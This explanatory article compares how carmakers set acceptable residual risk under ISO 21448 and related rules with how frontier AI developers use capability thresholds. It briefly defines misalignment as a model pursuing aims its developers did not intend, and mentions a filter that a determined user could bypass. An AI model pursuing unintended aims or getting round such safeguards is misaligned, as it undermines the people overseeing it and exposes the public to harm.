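# Accepting residual risk in automated driving and at capability thresholds for frontier AI

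## Risk, residual risk and two ways of deciding that a system is safe enough

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. Every technology that can hurt people leaves some, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable and what evidence would show that a system stays within that limit. A carmaker that wants to release an automated driving system sets a tolerable rate of harm, then collects test results to show that the system stays below it. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly start by describing things a model might become able to do, such as helping an amateur make a known biological weapon. They require safeguards once a model can do them, then judge the remaining risk without an agreed numerical limit.

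### Risk and the limits people put on it

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the same definition for AI. A direct limit on risk must therefore specify both a kind of harm and a frequency. The paper reports that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

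Safety engineers measure both inherent risk, which is the level before any mitigation, and residual risk, which is the level afterwards (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Residual risk comes from hazards that engineers found but could only partly reduce, and from hazards that nobody found and that therefore have no measures against them. Risk from the undiscovered hazards is harder to estimate.

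An acceptance criterion is the stated level of risk below which a system counts as safe enough. ISO ties it to the absence of "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk that people would judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition includes no number, so the manufacturer has to supply and defend one. In ISO's example, the manufacturer uses traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident in a given number of kilometres. Some carmakers use a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. A criterion can also be qualitative. For example, engineers can use a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle, as the comparison for how hard a lane-keeping system may tug at the steering when it is wrong.

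The validation target is the amount and result of testing that would show that the system meets the acceptance criterion, for example no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours. The criterion concerns what happens to people on the road, and it stays the same whether the developer tests on a track or on public roads. Each validation target applies to one method of testing, and a single criterion may need several targets. Because a system can pass by luck, ISO asks for enough testing to give "a sufficient level of confidence".

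### Harm from a system that works as built

Safety engineering for car electronics long meant guarding against malfunctions, such as a failed chip, a short circuit or a software bug. The standard for this work is ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible harm, how often the car is in a situation where the event could occur, and how easily the driver or others could control it. These ratings give an integrity level, which determines the safety measures the engineers must apply.

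*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that those levels have no explicit acceptance criterion behind them, and that there is no figure for how much risk the measures remove. This mattered little for driver assistance, because a person could overrule the system, and what a human driver could handle served as an unwritten standard of acceptable risk. From Level 3 upwards on the industry's scale of automation, the system watches the road itself, so that standard no longer works. A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers of such systems to define acceptance criteria and derive their validation targets from them.

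ISO 26262 also assumes that the function is safe as long as everything works to specification. This does not hold for automated driving, because a car that has to perceive its surroundings can cause harm even when every component works as specified. ISO 21448 covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

Suppose a car with cameras as its only forward sensors is driving west late in the afternoon. The low sun shines into the lens and washes out the image, and the software loses track of a van that has stopped ahead. No component has malfunctioned. The sun is the *triggering condition*, the circumstance that sets off the problem. The limited ability of the camera and software to cope with glare is the *functional insufficiency*. This is an insufficiency of performance; if the engineers had not specified what the car should do when it cannot see, there would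 also be an insufficiency of specification. The car's failure to brake is the *hazardous behaviour*. Harm follows if the van is close enough and nobody intervenes.

One step in this chain does not always lead to the next. A detector that misses the van in a single camera frame usually does no damage, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, because the car can brake a little harder a moment later. Missing it frame after frame causes the crash. A failure to brake on an empty road hurts no one. Hazardous behaviour is therefore more frequent than harm, and limiting one does not by itself set a limit on the other.

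The example is close to a real investigation. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software engaged in conditions such as glare and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The software relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed stage. It was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in direct sunlight, fog and smoke (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

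NHTSA's allegation concerns the missing warning more than the blinded camera, and ISO 21448 can account for both. In one of the standard's examples, a perception weakness leads to harm only if a driver-monitoring camera fails to notice an inattentive driver at the same time. Tesla later started work on an update to the function that detects degraded vision. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, and the other six illustrate the residual risk that remains after a safety measure.

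### The sequence in ISO 21448

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the standard's order of work in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*. For the car in low sun, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. **Specify.** Engineers write down what the system does and its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which it is meant to work.
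2. **Find the hazards.** They list what the vehicle might do that could hurt someone, whatever the cause. "Does not brake for a stopped vehicle" goes on the list. They may drop a behaviour only if each hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless.
3. **Set acceptance criteria** for the risk that will remain from each behaviour still on the list.
4. **Look for triggering conditions** and the weaknesses they expose. Low sun turns up here. If the car's response is not good enough, the engineers improve the sensors, restrict where or when the system runs, or have it hand control to the driver, and then go back to the first step.
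5. **Test the known scenarios**, for instance by staging glare on a track or in simulation.
6. **Search for unknown scenarios**, largely by driving long distances on real roads and seeing what happens.
7. **Decide on release**, on the strength of a written argument that the residual risk meets the criteria.
8. **Monitor the cars in use**, and check among other things whether the estimate of residual risk at release was right.

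Steps 5 and 6 yield different kinds of knowledge. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. If a car brakes correctly in every staged sunset, the tests show that it handles that one scenario well. To compare the system with an acceptance criterion, which is normally an average, the developer also needs to know how often each bad scenario occurs and how many remain undiscovered. There is no wide agreement on how much testing that takes.

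The last step depends on good records, because an estimate of residual risk is hard to correct later if the company cannot reliably find its own failures. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and it believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. This generality limits the comparison with cars. A carmaker can list the roads on which a system will drive, but people will use a frontier model to write software, plan experiments and do many things its developer never listed.

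Two dangers dominate the discussion. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. *Misalignment* means that the model itself pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses "misuse" differently. There the word covers a driver who falls asleep or switches the system on in the wrong place, and it excludes anyone who intends harm. A separate standard covers cyberattacks on vehicles. The SOTIF procedure thus deliberately excludes the AI developer's central worry.

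A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that calls for set safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs or tighter security around the model. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, in creating known threats. The framework rules out deploying such a model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

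Companies based their thresholds on capabilities because they can test for them. A developer can give a model a set of virology problems and count the right answers, but the chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic depends on people the developer will never meet. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. It leaves out how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared.

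The description of an ability can also be vague. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* asks that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, a standard that makes just as much sense for capability thresholds. OpenAI's biological threshold might not meet this standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text does not settle whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Estimates of expected harm under these two readings would differ by a factor of ten thousand.

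### When to act, and how much risk may remain

The two procedures answer different questions, because a capability threshold determines when a developer must act and an acceptance criterion determines how much risk may remain once it has acted.

Two companies could have identical models, both above the biological threshold. One might give access to a few hundred vetted researchers, while the other might open its model to the public behind a filter that a determined user can get around in an afternoon. Both would have added safeguards, but the remaining risk would differ. The threshold doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and only a limit on residual risk could.

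Weak evidence can be enough to trigger safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, having placed earlier models at the lower "High" level. Failing to rule out a capability is a sensible reason to start protecting against it, but does not help in deciding whether the protection is adequate. The EU's AI Act has an even cruder trigger, which imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Koessler and colleagues regard such compute thresholds as a first filter, unfit for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

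Carmakers also use triggers. The screening in step 2 above is one, because a behaviour stays on the list for further work if it could be both uncontrollable and harmful. Carmakers later use the acceptance criterion to judge whether that work was enough. AI frameworks also have an acceptance criterion, "sufficiently minimized". It is qualitative, which ISO 21448 permits, but it specifies no level of risk, so it is hard to say what test result would show that a company had met it.

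Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from limits on risk. A company would first set a limit, for example that the chance of criminals using its system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where a model without safeguards would exceed the limit. In 2024 they still advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capabilities were still usually used as a proxy for risk, which made safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

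Better estimates might close part of that gap. It is less clear that they could close all of it, because the statistics behind a car's validation target suit some dangers much better than others. In ISO's worked example for emergency braking, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the calculation assumes that hazardous events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. That is a tolerable approximation for a hazard without intent, such as low sun blinding a camera. It is a worse one for deliberate misuse of an AI model, because a person who finds a way past the safeguards will use it again and may tell others.

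## How carmakers set the level of harm they will accept

ISO 21448 does not require a numerical acceptance criterion, but the four rationales it suggests for justifying one are all quantitative (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). They are positive risk balance, GAMAB (a French abbreviation for "generally at least as good as"), minimum endogenous mortality, and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Each compares the car's risk with some benchmark, and a car can pass under one rationale but fail under another.

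### Limits from railway safety

All of these except positive risk balance already appear in the European railway standard EN 50126. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) applied them to German motorways in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, assuming that a person drives 4,000 km a year on these motorways.

GAMAB requires a new system to carry no more risk overall than an existing system whose risk people already accept. For automated driving on motorways, the obvious reference is manual driving there, and the figures in the paper imply about 1.5 deaths per billion kilometres, or one death every 660 million kilometres. Because the comparison covers overall risk, a new system may do worse in some situations if it does better in others.

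Minimum endogenous mortality bases its limit on the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten years old, rather than on traffic data. Any single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, because people live with the risks of several technical systems at once. With recent German mortality tables, the limit is 2.5 deaths per million people per year. If each person drives 4,000 km a year, that is one death every 1.6 billion km, more than twice as strict as GAMAB. The limit per kilometre becomes stricter as people drive more. At 20,000 km a year, each kilometre would have to be five times safer to stay within the same annual limit.

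ALARP sets two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one requires no action. Between them, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. EN 50126 gives no values for the limits, so Junietz and colleagues borrow them from an engineering consultancy, which put the upper limit near the yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 10,000, and the lower limit near the chance of being struck by lightning, about 1 in 10 million. That lower limit is ten times stricter than the one British nuclear regulators use. Because the upper limit is a thousand times the lower one and companies must weigh costs in between, two companies could agree on the limits, apply ALARP in good faith, and still release cars with very different risks.

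At 4,000 km a year, the limits compare as follows.

| Rationale | Benchmark | Deaths per million people per year | One death every |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Manual driving on German motorways | 6 | 660 million km |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Death rate at about age ten, divided by 20 | 2.5 | 1.6 billion km |
| ALARP, upper limit | Dying on the road | 100 | 40 million km |
| ALARP, lower limit | Being struck by lightning | 0.1 | 40 billion km |

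Junietz and colleagues add the GAMAB and mortality limits together for the person using the system, rather than picking the strictest limit. They reason that a new technology brings some new risk and that the user gets a benefit in return. The sum is 2.15 deaths per billion km, about 40% more than with manual driving, so a car at that limit would fail a positive risk balance.

### Positive risk balance

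In 2017 the German transport ministry's ethics commission concluded that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a positive balance of risks. Two years later BMW Group released an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, which summarised ways to demonstrate such a balance through testing but did not claim to be a standard.

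The commission's rule lacked a unit of measurement, so BMW's engineers proposed the average distance between collisions. On German motorways, the distance between fatal collisions involving a passenger car varied from 591 to 782 million km depending on the year. Two companies building identical systems could therefore have had quite different targets just because they started in different years. So the engineers averaged five years of data and set the target two standard deviations above the average distance. They recommended a further safety factor for things that developers have to guess, such as how often obstacles lie on the road. They modelled this on drug regulation, which uses a factor of ten to cover uncertainty about doses for humans.

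BMW's engineers also had to decide which human crashes to count. If the system never drives faster than 130 km/h, a person who crashes at 180 km/h is outside its operational design domain, but the crash would probably not have happened with the system in control. The engineers included such crashes in the human baseline. This credits the system with a real benefit but also makes the target easier to meet.

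In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system has to satisfy

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the number of incidents per hour at a given level of injury or worse, and k is a safety factor greater than one. In the paper's invented example, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. Each level includes the worse ones, so the human rates are 900, 150 and 10 per billion hours. With a safety factor of 2, the system's limits would be 450, 75 and 5. It has to meet all three, so a manufacturer cannot offset extra deaths with fewer slight injuries.

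Werling and colleagues count only crashes that the system causes, leaving out those that result from other people's misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. BMW's earlier proposal counted crashes regardless of fault. Either rule can work if it applies to both the human and the system figures. If the human figure includes crashes in which a lorry hits a car from behind at the end of a queue, but the system figure leaves them out, the system will look safer than it is.

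### A criterion for emergency braking

ISO 21448 works through a narrower case, a hazardous behaviour of automatic emergency braking in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind runs into it. The standard requires needless braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, because a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

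The calculation starts from traffic statistics:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between two such collisions. If vehicles in a country drive 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, B is 3 million km, and the system may brake needlessly at most once in that distance. Where the statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the upper estimate of distance and the lower estimate of collisions, which both make B longer and the limit stricter.

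Engineers can then adjust the result. A safety factor of 2 would change the limit to one needless braking event every 6 million km. Another factor, below one, removes collisions in which the driver in front braked for a good reason, because these are a poor benchmark for needless braking. Engineers estimate the share of such collisions, for instance by simulation. If it were half, the limit would then become one every 12 million km.

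This limit is cautious because it counts every needless braking as a collision, although often nobody is close behind. Engineers can correct for that by splitting the criterion into smaller limits for the steps that lead to harm. But the limit is also lenient, because the benchmark includes every rear-end collision and emergency braking typically cannot prevent them all. If it could prevent only a third of them, a true balance would require a limit three times as strict. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an additional factor to account for this.

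### No accidents in the whole fleet

ISO 21448 permits other rationales, but Betschinske and colleagues know of only one, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet, Ebel and Müller proposed in 2023. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has since proposed a version for systems that contain AI.

Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025) starts from a rate of one death per billion hours of use. If a company sells 100,000 cars and each owner uses the system for 1,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 100 million hours. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or nearly 10%. With a million cars, that chance rises to 63%. According to Fraunhofer, such rates are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical systems in cars. Under the new rationale it describes, a critical event must be so unlikely that none is expected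 in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime.

Since such events almost never happen, the method counts violations of safety goals instead of accidents, and weights them by how dangerous they are. The simplest weights come from the integrity levels in ISO 26262, which run from A to D. A violation at level D counts fully, and each step down reduces the weight tenfold, so ten violations at level C count as one at level D. Fraunhofer acknowledges that engineers often assign these levels based on the worst case, whereas the method needs averages. Finer weights require expert judgement, and the method might not be usable if experts have no reasonable basis for that judgement.

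For automated driving, this limit would be far stricter than matching human drivers. At an average of 100 km/h, the 100 million hours in the example correspond to 10 billion km. Human drivers on German motorways would cause about 15 deaths over that distance at the rate above. The two figures are not quite comparable, because many of those deaths result from somebody else's mistake and would not count as a violation by the system. Even so, the limit is harder to meet for a system that drives all the time than for a function that occasionally applies the brakes. Because the limit depends on fleet size, a car that is acceptable in a small trial might become unacceptable if it sold widely.

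### What the law requires

The benchmark in European law is a competent and careful human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers Level 4 systems, with UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems. Both regulations treat a risk as unreasonable if its overall level for occupants and other road users is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither defines risk or safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to careful and competent human drivers.

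The EU regulation ties a manufacturer's acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain and gives accident statistics as an example of a source for them. UN Regulation 157 has no such link, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* regards as a minor weakness. The link can matter because, as Werling and colleagues point out, a manufacturer who restricts a system to easier roads may face a stricter criterion, since people also have fewer accidents there.

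ISO 21448 also has some legal weight. UN Regulation 157 requires auditors to be competent in the standard. Putze and colleagues report that in Germany, compliance with it is enough for a safety assessment to count as state of the art.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as number 185. Manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), which analyses a parallel draft, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Manufacturers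 must also keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

The EU defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a careful driver, so a car that drives as well as one poses no unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the parallel UN draft of January 2026 requires both freedom from unreasonable risk and the performance of a competent and careful driver. Under that wording, a car might drive as well as a careful person and still pose an unreasonable risk.

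It is also hard to estimate a careful driver's death rate from national accident figures, which include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such drivers covered a tenth of all kilometres but caused 40% of deaths, the death rate for everybody else would be two-thirds of the average. A car that matched the average would then have 1.5 times the death rate of a careful driver. The figures also reflect guardrails and the assistance systems already in cars, so the baseline changes as manual cars become safer. AI developers have a similar problem with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

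A safety factor can make up some of the difference between average and careful drivers, but BMW's engineers introduced theirs to cover statistical and engineering uncertainty. A manufacturer that uses the same factor for both purposes may have less of a margin than it thinks.

### Whether a better average is enough

The ethics commission's rule and the EU definition both refer to total harm, which can fall even as the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars driving the same distance would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians, who may benefit little from the technology, would face 50% more risk.

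Such shifts could happen in practice. BMW's engineers simulated an illustrative motorway system and found that it reduced crash risk in most scenarios, for example by 57% when another car cut in. When the car approached the end of a traffic jam, or a pedestrian crossed the road, the crash rate stayed the same or rose slightly, which a positive overall balance would conceal. The collisions with pedestrians were less severe, which might compensate for any increase in crashes.

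A fleet's good average safety record also does not excuse negligence, such as when an automated car runs a red light and kills a cyclist because of a fault its maker knew about. Similarly, a court would not excuse a human driver who ran a red light just because they had stopped at every one for the previous twenty years.

Koopman and Widen, whose work Nolte and colleagues review, argue that safety should cover more than net physical or monetary harm, and they propose a broader concept of "loss" that includes negative effects on society. Nolte and colleagues agree that the assessment should include ethical and legal considerations, but they think the existing definition of risk can accommodate them if engineers widen what they count as harm. They also warn against treating safety as the complete absence of risk. A car that braked for every shadow would protect pedestrians but be useless as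 transport, so developers have to trade some safety for mobility.

ISO 21448 requires developers to consider more than average risk. Putze and colleagues explain that a developer must meet the acceptance criteria and also show that no known scenario could create an unreasonable risk "for specific road users". If the pedestrian scenario in BMW's simulation were dangerous enough, the system would fail this condition however many other crashes it prevented. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" here, and the condition covers only known scenarios, so the developer has to rely on an average for the rest.

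Junietz and colleagues defend averages on different grounds, and would even accept a temporary increase in risk. According to Airbus data they cite, each new generation of airliners had more fatal accidents per flight at its introduction than the existing ones, but the fewest after five to ten years. They argue that requiring proof before release would have prevented this progress, and that delaying automated cars could likewise lead to more deaths. They therefore suggest that society at first accept a rise in fatal accidents of one standard deviation above the trend, or about 23 a year on German motorways. Once all cars are automated, the rate should be three standard deviations below the trend.

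The choice of averaging period is therefore central. Over thirty years the balance might be strongly positive, but the people who die in the first few years are not the people the technology saves later. The aviation record shows that earlier generations of aircraft improved, but it does not guarantee that automated cars will, which is why Junietz and colleagues make close monitoring and rapid updates a condition of early release.

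They also propose a separate limit for people who are not using the system. Automated cars as a whole may add a risk of death of no more than 1 in 4 million per year for each such person, a tenth of the mortality limit above. This is the most direct answer to the worry about pedestrians, because fewer deaths among occupants cannot compensate for exceeding the limit. However, it does little in the early years, because the permitted risk per car is higher when there are fewer automated cars on the road. By the paper's calculation, the limit for users, which applies to the rate of fatal accidents no matter who dies in them, is stricter until Germany has about 1.6 million automated cars.

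## From acceptable harm to a limit for each triggering condition

An acceptance criterion limits harm, for example to one severe injury in a given number of hours. Engineers cannot adjust that rate directly, but they can change how often the car brakes for no reason or how well it handles fog. They therefore estimate how likely a behaviour is to cause an injury, and use that probability to calculate how often the behaviour can occur without exceeding the limit on harm.

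### Working backwards from the injury

An annex of ISO 21448 gives a formula for this, which Putze and colleagues analyse:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(exposure) is the chance that the behaviour happens where it can hurt someone. P(no control) is the chance that nobody involved prevents the accident, and P(severity) is the chance that the accident is as severe as the harm in question. The highest tolerable R is A divided by the product of the three probabilities.

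In an invented example, a car sometimes brakes hard on the motorway for an obstacle that isn't there. The manufacturer accepts at most one severe injury from this in 10 million hours of driving. When the car brakes, there is a 5% chance that another vehicle is close behind. Its driver fails to avoid a collision 20% of the time, and 10% of these collisions cause a severe injury. Multiplying 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.001, so one needless braking in a thousand ends in a severe injury. The car may therefore brake needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours.

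Engineers can then divide the behaviour rate by cause:

R = f × p

Here f is how often the car meets a triggering condition, and p is the chance that it then behaves hazardously. Suppose the sensors can mistake a low steel bridge for a stopped lorry, and the car passes under such a bridge once in 10 hours. If bridges were the only cause of needless braking, the car could brake at 1 bridge in 1,000 and stay within a limit of one needless braking in 10,000 hours. If ten such conditions, each met once in 10 hours, share that limit equally, each may cause one needless braking in 100,000 hours, so the car may brake at only 1 bridge in 10,000.

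The car can be allowed a higher failure rate in conditions it rarely meets. With the same share of the budget, it could fail 1 time in 100 in a condition it met once in 1,000 hours, and every time in a condition it met once in 100,000 hours. Werling and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole traffic scenarios. In one of their illustrative examples, a tree falls just in front of the car in a motorway traffic jam. They estimate that this happens six times in a billion hours and assume that the car never reacts, which leads to six severe injuries in 10 billion hours. They accept this risk without any safety measure. By contrast, the car meets a vehicle that partly blocks the lane every 50 hours. To stay within a budget of one death in a billion hours, it may fail to react in only 1 of 2 million such encounters.

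Some conditions last for a while, so counting encounters makes little sense. For these, Werling and colleagues multiply the fraction of driving time spent in the condition by the hourly failure rate in that condition. If the car in the invented example spent 1% of its time in fog, and fog received one of the ten shares, the limit would be one needless braking per 1,000 hours of fog.

### Finding the conditions and their frequencies

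Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, list triggering conditions for a driverless robot that detects obstacles with four lidars (laser distance sensors). They divide broad categories such as weather into specific conditions such as heavy snow, then ask developers and other experts how each might affect the robot. Fog droplets can look like an object and set off the emergency brake. Heavy snow can shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot detects an obstacle too late, and heavy rain can make the road too slippery for it to stop in time.

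The analysis rates severity and exposure in broad classes. These classes are enough to show which conditions need attention, but the formula requires frequencies. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), traffic data, weather records and road-maintenance reports need a new kind of analysis before they can provide those frequencies. For example, a weather station records how much rain fell, but the manufacturer needs to know how often its cars will drive in rain heavy enough to cause a failure.

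Expósito Jiménez and colleagues start by adding one condition at a time because this makes the cause of a hazard easier to identify, but this approach can miss conditions that matter only in combination. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They generated the data from a formula in which the blocking vehicle's angle affects detection only when the approaching car is driving fast. In a 100-run experiment, they changed one factor at a time and kept the others at their low setting. The angle therefore varied only at low speed and showed no significant effect. A second experiment, which covered all 16 combinations of four factors in 96 runs, did show the angle's effect.

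### Where the simple product goes wrong

Putze and colleagues object that the ISO formula links one behaviour to one harm, although several behaviours can cause the same harm. They give the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. A car that does not recognise the ice may follow too closely and be hit when it falls. A car may also swerve to avoid falling ice, cut the manoeuvre short because a vehicle is in the next lane, and be hit anyway. Both routes lead to the same injuries, so both have to count towards the same limit. In its example, ISO does not add such routes together or note that leaving this step out is a simplification.

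Engineers carry out the ISO steps separately for each hazardous behaviour, so they could easily make the mistake of giving each one the car's whole allowance for harm. If that allowance were one severe injury in 10 million hours and a manufacturer gave it to each of five behaviours, the car could meet every limit and still cause five severe injuries in 10 million hours.

The ISO example also treats the three probabilities as known from field data and the same for every system, but Putze and colleagues point out that they depend on where and how the car drives. Even a preference for motorway routes changes how often there is a truck ahead. In the braking example, a system that worked only in traffic jams would almost always have a vehicle close behind. If the exposure factor rose from 5% to 50%, the car would be allowed to brake needlessly only once in 100,000 hours.

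Their remaining objection is that each probability should take account of everything earlier in the chain, but the severity factor in the ISO formula depends only on the step before it. Suppose drivers following the car fail to avoid a collision 20% of the time on average, but 60% of the time in fog. If the car brakes needlessly only in fog, it will cause three times as many injuries as the formula predicts, even though the average was correct. Werling and colleagues describe a similar case with trucks, which can be harder for a sensor to track and can also make a collision more or less harmful than one with a car.

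Putze and colleagues propose a replacement:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event, and H the harm. A hazardous event occurs when the hazard created by the behaviour coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone. The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | T) is the chance of the behaviour when the condition is present. The sum covers every known combination of condition, behaviour and event that could lead to the harm. It is an upper limit because it counts an accident twice if two combinations occur together. Engineers can subtract the overlaps if the result is too cautious, but this requires more evidence.

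The budget in the invented example is a simple case of this sum. Each of the ten conditions contributes one needless braking in 100,000 hours, and each braking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe injury. Together, the conditions reach the limit of one severe injury in 10 million hours. This total is valid only if the 1 in 1,000 chance holds for every condition, and the case of fog shows why it might not.

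The repaired formula therefore requires much more work than the original. Every probability depends on the system, so the manufacturer has to support each one with evidence or explain why it can do without. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze et al., 2023) also gives a shorter version that leaves out the hazardous event and goes straight from behaviour to harm. This version has fewer factors to estimate, but the last one covers more. Putze and colleagues left how to obtain all these probabilities to future research.

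### Redundant sensors and shared failures

A single sensor may not be able to achieve one error in 10,000 bridges. Developers can combine several weaker sensors instead, for example by letting the car make an emergency stop only if at least two out of a camera, a radar and a lidar report an obstacle. If each sensor wrongly reports one at 1 bridge in 200, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at the same bridge is about

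3 × (1/200)² = 1 in 13,000

This is within the limit, although each sensor alone would be 50 times over it. Voting also lets the car brake for a real obstacle that one sensor misses.

Redundancy also reduces the amount of testing needed. In an example by Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's chance of failure as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives even the sensor with no misses a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, or a hundred times as many encounters.

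The calculation does not hold if the sensors fail together. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. Suppose that 1 bridge in 1,000 has a shape that causes both sensors to err. The car will then brake at 1 bridge in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. But each sensor's error rate rises only from 5 to 6 in 1,000, so engineers who tested the sensors separately would hardly notice.

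Errors over time can be correlated in the same way. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set limits on patterns of errors, such as the total time for which a detector loses an obstacle as the car approaches it. If a detector missed one frame in 100 and the misses were independent, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row would be 10^-20. But if low sun caused the first miss, the sun will still be low for the next nine frames, so a run of ten misses might be only a little rarer than a single miss.

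Werling and colleagues recommend that developers reduce shared failures by using sensors that work on different physical principles and by training the software on separate data. They consider it impossible to eliminate every shared cause, so the risk estimate has to include those that remain. The same problem affects estimates of AI misuse that multiply the probabilities of several steps, because a skilled attacker may find every step easier.

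### Simulating the residual risk

Werling and colleagues use simulation to account for these dependencies. For each hazardous scenario, they draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability distribution for each factor. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. The network can connect both effects to rain, so the simulation will often combine late detection with long braking distances. Treating them as independent would underestimate the risk.

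The numbers come from cars already on the road, which show how often a scenario occurs and under what conditions; from test-track experiments, which show how the new sensors perform; and from accident data, which show how likely an injury is at a given collision speed. The computer draws a random set of conditions from the network, works out whether the car would crash and at what speed, and records the chance of injury. It repeats this many times, then multiplies the average chance of injury by the frequency of the scenario to get the scenario's residual risk. The car is ready for release only when the total over all scenarios meets the acceptance criterion.

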